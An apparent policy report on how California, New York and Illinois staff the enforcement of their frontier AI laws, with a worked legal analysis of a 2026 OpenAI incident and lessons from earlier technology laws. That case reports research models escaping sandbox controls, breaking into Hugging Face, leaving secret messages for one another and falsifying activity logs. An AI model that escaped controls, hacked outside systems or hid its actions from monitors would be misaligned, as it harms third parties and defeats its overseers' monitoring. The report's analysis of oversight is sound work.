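# Staffing the enforcement of state frontier AI laws

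## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and who carries them out?

Frontier AI laws regulate the most powerful general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Three US states have passed one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

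The California, Illinois and New York laws require the biggest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a document explaining how they deal with the risk of a catastrophe. Every frontier developer must also report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws requires a company to get a model approved before releasing it. State employees must read and interpret the information they receive and decide whether to act. In California and Illinois, these employees work mainly in emergency-management agencies, while in New York they work in a new office inside the financial regulator.

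### Which models, companies and risks the laws cover

California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions, often word for word. All three define a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

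Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the heavier duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law does not cover firms that only use, host or build on somebody else's model. The law does cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists among the companies that must register with the state.

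*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
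- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude dangerous information if people can get substantially the same information from a public source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. Other enforcers therefore handle biased hiring software and ordinary consumer fraud, and the agencies' new caseload consists of rare events and companies' predictions about them.

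### How the three laws came about

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the steps from that veto, through an expert working group, to the new bill. The experts included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three summed up their report's principles as transparency and "trust but verify". SB 53 follows the report on transparency, but it doesn't require audits, so it leaves most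 of the verifying to whatever staff the state can assign.

Amendments on 5 September 2025 wrote the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act into the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a state Senate bill analysis. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than four months after those amendments.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum, she complained that it lacked specificity and said that the legislature had agreed to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed and replaced the earlier text. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison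 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version also sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment moved the act's start from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027, which gave the state nine months to set up that office.

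Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' report from the ceremony, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. The act borrows heavily from the other two states' laws and adds a yearly independent audit, the first such mandate in any state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

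### What developers must publish

The central document is the *frontier AI framework*, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

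The statutes list the subjects a framework must cover but let the company decide what to say about them. Summaries sometimes overstate this duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for example, lists independent assessments as a required part of a framework, but SB 53 only requires the developer to describe its approach to using third parties. New York's law is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The state might be able to use that phrase to challenge a vague framework, though nobody has tried yet.

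A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law in all three states. So does a developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. To prove a violation, an official therefore has to compare what the company did with what it promised, and those promises differ from one developer to the next.

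All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may include all this in the system card or model card that usually accompanies a release. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

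Developers may black out parts of these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 has no routine procedure for giving it to the state. New York's office doesn't automatically receive even the published framework, although it may write a rule requiring developers to submit it.

### What developers must report in confidence

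Two kinds of report go to the state and stay out of public view. One concerns *critical safety incidents*, which the laws define as any of four events:

- unauthorized access to, or theft or modification of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

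Only deception counts without death, injury or property damage, and it will probably be the hardest of the four to judge.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from reasonable belief. The duty to report covers every frontier developer, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a duty of large ones. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states cut the time to 24 hours. That warning goes to whichever authority fits the incident, which could be a police force or a public safety agency and need not be the office that handles AI reports.

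The other confidential document is a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Large frontier developers submit these *internal-use risk summaries* every three months by default, so the states will receive them regularly even in a year without incidents. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider asking New York for less frequent filing.

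Public-records laws don't apply to either kind of report, and even within the agency, California limits internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Outsiders will mostly have to judge the agencies' work from anonymized yearly summaries. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's begin on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029.

SB 53 and the Illinois act also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no such provision.

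### Penalties, fees and starting dates

In each state, the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois also counts a missing audit as a violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of more than $500 million, though penalties for several violations could add up.

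These penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty if it does neither.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, which they must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states recover the cost of running the law from these developers in proportional shares. The agency that receives the statements can itself impose a penalty, after notice and a hearing, of $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus any unpaid share of the agency's costs. California's SB 53 requires neither registration nor a fee, so the state has to pay for the work from other money.

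Most duties take effect when the acts do. The exception is Illinois, where the framework and audit requirements begin only on 1 January 2028, according to both the statute and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois sections on registration and whistleblowers apply from 1 January 2027. As the act is worded, the sections on incident reports and internal-use risk summaries also apply from that date, because it sets no later one for them.

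### Which agency does what

Four bodies are responsible for most of the work of receiving reports and bringing lawsuits in California and New York: the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and the two states' attorneys general. In Illinois, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), a single agency, are responsible for this work.

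| Task | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
| Receives internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS |
| Receives protected employee reports | Attorney general | No provision in the act | IEMA-OHS or attorney general |
| Registers large developers | No register | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS |
| Makes rules | Cal OES, only to recognize equivalent federal reporting standards | DIGIT, for the whole act | No general power; IEMA-OHS sets the registration form and recognizes equivalent federal standards |
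| Investigates | No express power in the act; Cal OES reviews incident reports, attorney general reviews employee reports | No express power in the act; DIGIT reviews incident reports and can refer them to the attorney general | No express power in the act; IEMA-OHS and attorney general both review incident reports |
| Sues for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
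| Advises the legislature | Department of Technology on definitions; Cal OES and attorney general send yearly summaries | DIGIT, in a yearly report | IEMA-OHS, after consulting the attorney general, in a yearly report |

Investigation is the weakest part of the scheme. All three acts require an agency to "review" developers' incident reports, but none creates a power to inspect a company or demand its records. An attorney general who needs evidence has to rely on powers from other state law. In California, Cal OES sees the incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the attorney general decides whether to sue. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to other state agencies but does not require it to.

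Illinois links its two bodies more closely. IEMA-OHS builds the reporting channels in consultation with the attorney general, and both receive every incident report from a developer and the redacted audit reports. Under the statute, IEMA-OHS runs the register, collects the fees and can levy the daily registration penalty, while only the attorney general can sue for the larger amounts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them jointly, and less specifically, as having oversight and enforcement powers.

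New York's office, DIGIT, has the widest powers over the content of the law. Under section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text, it can write rules for the whole act and consider new reporting requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. Cal OES has no comparable powers. If 10^26 operations stops being a sensible threshold, California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the change takes effect only if the legislature passes it. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

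### Passing, implementing and enforcing a law

A state passes a law when the legislature votes for it and the governor signs it. The state then implements the law by building a secure channel for reports, writing forms and rules, reading submissions and producing yearly summaries. Officials enforce the law when they find that a developer has broken it and impose a consequence, which in these states usually means a lawsuit by the attorney general. A state can pass and implement a law competently and still never enforce it, either because developers comply or because nobody notices violations.

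By early December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, but the registration portal was open and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The first duties under Illinois's law were weeks from taking effect.

A budget can give an agency an *authorized position*, which is permission to fill a job and the money to pay for it. The agency then has to advertise, interview and hire before anyone in that job can read a report, and a new employee may need months to become useful. In New York, Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address early in 2026 and signed the final RAISE Act in March. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman,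 became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September. Before he started, existing DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law.

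## What must government staff be able to do to enforce these laws?

Most of the work is reading documents that companies have written about themselves. State employees must work out what a company is claiming, then decide whether the claim is true and whether anyone needs to act. The most important documents are the published frontier AI framework, the confidential internal-use risk summary and the incident report. No single specialist could judge all three. The table lists the decisions in roughly the order they arise. "Model evaluation" here means designing, running and interpreting tests of what an AI model can do.

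| Document or stage | What someone has to decide | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Does it cover the ten required subjects? | Legal reading |
| Published framework | Are the company's danger thresholds and tests meaningful? | Model evaluation, plus biology, chemistry or cybersecurity |
| Transparency report | Did the company do what its framework promised for this model? | Model evaluation, security |
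| Internal-use risk summary | Has the risk inside the company changed, and is anything missing? | Model evaluation, security, knowledge of how AI companies work |
| Incident report | Is anyone still in danger, and who else has to know? | Emergency management, cyber incident response |
| Incident report | Does the event meet the legal definition, and when did the company discover it? | Law, digital forensics, analysis of model behavior |
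| Employee report | Is the warning credible and specific? | Interviewing, investigation |
| Suspected violation | Can the state prove it in court? | Investigation, litigation, use of expert witnesses |
| Yearly summary | What can the state publish without identifying a company? | Data analysis, confidentiality |

### Reading a framework

A lawyer with a checklist can confirm that a framework covers all ten subjects. Judging the contents is much harder because SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) pointed out in its analysis of the bill.

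Frameworks tend to have a similar structure. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that every company policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies committed to testing whether a model was approaching a threshold and, if it was, to protecting its weights and limiting what users could do with it.

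Suppose a developer promises to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that gives a novice "meaningful help" in making a biological weapon. To check that promise, a biologist has to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and whether the company's test covers those steps or only textbook facts. An evaluator has to check that the test measured what the model can do. A model that refuses dangerous requests may score low even if it is able to answer them, which is why companies sometimes test with safeguards off. A security specialist has to find out whether the stronger safeguards were in place on the release date and worked. A lawyer has to decide whether "meaningful" is definite enough for a court to find that the company broke its promise.

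SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds, so government staff must work out what rule a developer has set before checking whether the developer broke it. Two developers can get the same score on the same test and have different obligations. With a conventional pollution limit, by contrast, the legislature or a regulator sets the number and an inspector measures against it.

Vague commitments are also legally safer for companies, because it is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to withhold any model that scores above 60 percent on a test. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with a February 2026 release, the company disputed the charge and called the framework's language ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Staff also need to keep old copies of frameworks, since developers can revise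 them and the version that matters is the one in force when the company acted.

Proving that a statement is misleading takes the same specialists and an investigator. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and it also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The sentence "our tests found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help with biological weapons" could be literally true of a company that ran one weak test. An evaluator can say how weak the test was, and a biologist can say how much that matters. But a statement made reasonably and in good faith is lawful, so the investigator also has to read internal messages and interview people to find out what the company's staff knew when they wrote it.

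### Reading an internal-use risk summary

SB 53 doesn't prescribe the contents of an internal-use risk summary, and the staff who read it don't see the assessment behind it. The useful questions are mostly comparisons, such as whether employees are using a more capable model than they were last quarter and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than the public version. Staff can also usefully ask which systems the model can reach and how the company would find out if the model got around the company's monitoring.

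In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and often to use more capable models than the public can. If so, a state could first learn of a dangerous capability from one of these summaries.

Staff who read the summaries must also notice what they leave out. A developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so one that assesses little has little to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report risk assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly. Staff can look for gaps by comparing the summary with the developer's framework, which has to explain how the developer assesses risk from internal use. If the framework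 describes regular tests for models that evade oversight and the summary doesn't mention any, staff have a reason to write to the developer.

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, creates a duty to review incident reports but doesn't clearly require anyone to review the internal-use summaries. Cal OES decides whether someone with technical knowledge studies them. Even storing them securely takes some skill, because leading AI companies' accounts of their own weak points would be well worth stealing.

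### Reading an incident report

An incident report can be very short, because the reporting channel only has to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES doesn't have to review them.

With that little information, someone must first decide whether the danger is over. They need to ask whether the model is still running, whether the victims know, and whether the same weakness could let a model into other organizations. An experienced cyber incident responder can ask these questions without knowing much about AI.

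To classify the event, a state reviewer needs some knowledge of both security forensics and model behavior. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what its models had done on the affected networks, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, according to OpenAI (2026). Forensic records can show that a model used a stolen password, but judging whether it was deceiving its developer or just pursuing the task it had requires an understanding of how models are trained and tested.

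Cal OES has to weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before it shares an incident report with anyone else in government. Staff need to take similar care with the anonymized yearly summary. There are so few large developers that one detail about the victim or the model could identify a company even after its name is removed.

If the facts suggest a violation, investigators and litigators take over. They have to secure records, question employees and find an expert who can explain a model evaluation to a judge. An attorney general can hire that expert for a single case, but that doesn't help staff recognize a possible violation in the first place.

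### A worked example: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the event mainly to a research model used only inside the company. As far as anyone has reported, no human told the models to attack Hugging Face. Did California law require OpenAI to report this?

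Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. These are theft of or tampering with model weights, a catastrophe, and loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

Nobody has reported an injury from the breach, which rules out SB 53's weights and loss-of-control categories, however "loss of control" is defined. Many people would call the event a loss of control in the ordinary sense. John Lindsay of OpenAI told a legislative hearing on 10 August that such terms have "technical and legal meanings" that depend partly on whether humans could contain the model's actions, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

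The catastrophe category comes closer, because a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight can create a catastrophic risk. But the attack would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. If the damage were nearer the threshold, someone would have to estimate the value of the stolen data. A fall in the victim's share price wouldn't count, since the Assembly committee's analysis lists lost equity value among the exclusions.

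Even people who follow the law closely mix up these categories. At the August hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, described loss of control as requiring harm on that scale, although it requires only one injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the reporting duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which omits deception, the one category that might fit the escape.

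The deception category applies only when all its elements are present. The first is that the model must be a frontier model. OpenAI calls its research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the legal test is the number of computing operations used in training, so a reviewer would have to ask for that figure. Whether a model meets this test could decide some cases. Anthropic also found that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests, and its representative told the August hearing that one of those models was "non frontier".

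The model must also have deceived OpenAI. Tricking Hugging Face doesn't count, so the relevant conduct is what the models did inside OpenAI's network. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public reporting didn't show whether the models had tried to hide their efforts. More details came out on 26 August. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsified logs look a lot like deception, but they clearly fit the statute only if the model falsified them to fool OpenAI's security monitors, rather than to satisfy the program that scored the test. A reviewer would need the original logs, a description of which people and programs relied on them, and the models' written reasoning. Competent reviewers could still disagree about whether "deceptive" requires something like intent, and about whether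 exploiting a software flaw to escape is deceptive at all.

It is still disputed whether the evaluation exception covers OpenAI's test. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI was testing hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment and hadn't designed the test to elicit deception. Their reading seems better. But it could also be argued that OpenAI should have expected its models to attack a barrier, because it switched off safeguards and gave them a hacking task. The test plan, the models' instructions and any discussion of what the staff expected would help settle this.

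Arnold and Llerena think the last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, and that this event was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A reviewer could reply that the models had just carried out, without instruction, a type of conduct named in the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also sets no baseline for "increased", which could mean riskier than the previous model, riskier than the company had believed, or riskier than the public version.

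OpenAI's findings can support either side. According to the company's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT. This suggests a modest risk to the public, but it is weaker evidence about the risk inside the company, where the models were running with reduced safeguards. A reviewer would want to know how the company measured the drop, how hard it was to get past the original barrier, and how much effort it took to stop the models.

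Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was plainly right about three of the four categories, and he may have had information that the public lacked. On the fourth, deception, his answer was reasonable based on the July facts. But Lindsay declined to give a legal classification at the same hearing because OpenAI was still investigating, and METR's findings about falsified logs came out 16 days later. By the end of August, whether the breach met the deception threshold was much less clear and depended mostly on how a reader understood "materially increased catastrophic risk".

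If the event was reportable, someone would also have to establish when OpenAI discovered it, because the reporting period starts then. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Both came before the break-in, but if the reportable conduct was deception inside OpenAI's network, the reporting period could have started before the models accessed Hugging Face. A lawyer can frame this question, but answering it requires someone who can read a security alert and judge what a competent engineer would have understood from it.

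The published investigations don't fully answer that question. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying the models' behavior. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. METR acknowledged, in comments reported by The Decoder, that a fuller inquiry, covering whether particular training had caused the behavior, could take weeks or months. Lindsay estimated the material at billions of agent actions. A state doesn't need to repeat all that work, but its staff have to know what to ask for. CyberScoop reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a subpoena is of limited use if the person drafting it doesn't know which records an AI company keeps.

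Clearer laws could make some of these judgments unnecessary. OpenAI has proposed amending SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It is much easier to determine whether a model got past another company's security than whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena likewise want reporting of theft or loss of control even without harm, and of unexpected events that reveal safety failures. Under such rules, companies and officials would spend less time arguing about definitions, but companies would send more reports and officials would have to read them.

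### Can the public do the reading?

One can reasonably argue that states need few experts to enforce these laws, because the laws rely on disclosure. On this view, researchers, journalists, competitors and employees read what the companies publish and complain when something is wrong, so the state only has to keep reporting channels open and occasionally go to court. SB 53's findings describe whistleblower protection and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency.

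Events in 2026 give this view some support. A watchdog group outside government made the allegation about OpenAI's framework, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. Arnold and Llerena, who want agencies to have more staff and expertise, observe that most of the people who analyzed the breach well were outside government. Even critics describe the system this way. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

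The reasoning behind SB 53, however, gives government a larger role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's report, sets out a "trust but verify" approach to reducing material risks without giving up the benefits of innovation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing this approach, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because companies have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Disclosure also gives legislators evidence for later laws, at a time when they risk acting too early on poor information or too late to prevent harm. According to the legislature's findings, timely incident reports are supposed to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" to dangerous capabilities.

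There is a fairly strong case for relying on outsiders to review published frameworks and transparency reports. A university biologist can critique a company's testing for weapons risks as well as a state employee can, and will probably know more. Outsiders can't read redacted text or compel testimony, but they can suggest to an attorney general what to investigate.

The argument fails for the confidential documents and for reports from protected employees, because outsiders can't obtain either through public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the incident information shared with legislators and the governor may have redactions to protect trade secrets. Journalists and researchers therefore can't compare one quarter's internal-use summary with the next, or tell a company that it has misclassified an incident in a report that only the state has seen.

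The legislature chose this arrangement. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internally used models public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Amendments made the assessments confidential and required summaries to be sent to Cal OES instead. They also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Both changes reduced outside review and left more of the checking to state staff.

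Because so few companies are covered, the number of specialists could be small, but together they would need a wide range of knowledge. Bringing them in temporarily may be difficult. SB 53 restricts internal-use summaries to people with a need to know, but doesn't specify whether a university biologist on a short contract would qualify. The statute permits sharing incident reports and employee reports with other agencies, but doesn't mention internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES may show a summary to an outside expert if none of its own staff can understand it.

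## What happens when a technology law has too few skilled staff?

Two earlier technology laws, one in New York City and one in California, relied on officials to check what other organizations reported about their own automated systems. Both times, officials accepted answers that outsiders later showed to be wrong or incomplete. A lack of technical skill contributed to the failure in New York and may have done so in California, but officials in both places also skipped checks that needed little expertise.

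### New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' compliance with the law, it was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of the results.

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool advances 50 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA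 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the law's first two years. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read DCWP's procedures. They also made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for questions and complaints, and repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies.

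The repeated review is the best evidence, because both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies. DCWP had found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. These concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies posted the results. DCWP declined to investigate all 17 fully, so nobody knows how many were real violations. Even if only a third were real, DCWP missed most of those.

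The 32 companies were also the easy cases, because they came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of employers that had posted bias audits. The sample couldn't have included an employer that used a hiring tool and posted no audit, which is arguably a worse violation.

To find those employers, the city relied mostly on complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and a weaker source, says the auditors made 12 test calls and the city received two real complaints in two years. With only 12 calls, the true share of misrouted complaints could be well above or below 75 percent. Even with a working phone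 line, applicants would have had no reason to call if the employer never told them about the software.

### How much of this was a staffing problem?

DCWP acknowledged that it had limited technical capability, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also told the auditors in its reply that it waited for complaints instead of looking for violations because its resources were limited. Neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt report how many employees worked on the law, so it isn't possible to compare the staff with the workload.

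Later testimony makes the claim about resources plausible. In March 2026, a deputy commissioner told the City Council that a complaint took six months to turn into an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, testified that the agency needed 34 more employees just to enforce a new law that stops delivery apps from cutting workers off without cause. These figures describe the agency's whole caseload after the audit period and don't measure how much time anyone spent on hiring software.

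DCWP did, however, have an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. National Law Review reports that DCWP didn't consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. DCWP also had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews but didn't use it. The auditors attributed the poor reviews to DCWP's failure to follow its own procedures.

Spotting some of the missed problems probably didn't require a specialist. Anyone with a checklist can see that a company hasn't posted a required summary, and an ordinary investigator can ask whether an auditor has financial ties to the company that sells the tool. But a reviewer without training could easily miss flaws in the data or the statistics. Hiring a data scientist and making someone fill in the workbook would each have fixed part of the problem.

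Understaffing may also explain why the help went unused, since an overworked investigator may not have time to fill in a workbook or set up a meeting with another department. DCWP's response to the audit gives this some support. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including consulting the technology office, training staff and tracking complaints properly. It refused to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Most of what it accepted would reorganize work it was already supposed to do, while everything it refused would have taken many additional hours. A short-staffed agency would respond this way, but so might one that considered the law a low priority.

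The law's wording also made enforcement harder. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. If an employer decides that its managers treat a tool's score as one factor among several, it posts nothing. To prove the employer wrong, the city would have to find out how those managers make decisions, which takes far more work than checking its website. A simpler definition would have let the same staff check more employers.

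There is some evidence that DCWP can improve its procedures in response to audits, though it comes from paid sick leave cases, which don't require staff to understand algorithms. The New York City Comptroller, a separate office from the state's, followed up on an earlier audit of how the agency enforced paid sick leave. DCWP had carried out 19 of the 21 recommendations, and the other two no longer applied. Its intake, investigations and litigation had improved as a result. The city's auditors expected these changes to strengthen enforcement but had not yet shown that they did.

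### California's inventory of its own algorithms

California's Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy, and to send the list to the legislature each year. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice.

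The California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies for its first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records answers from 198 of them (97 percent), and none reported a high-risk system.

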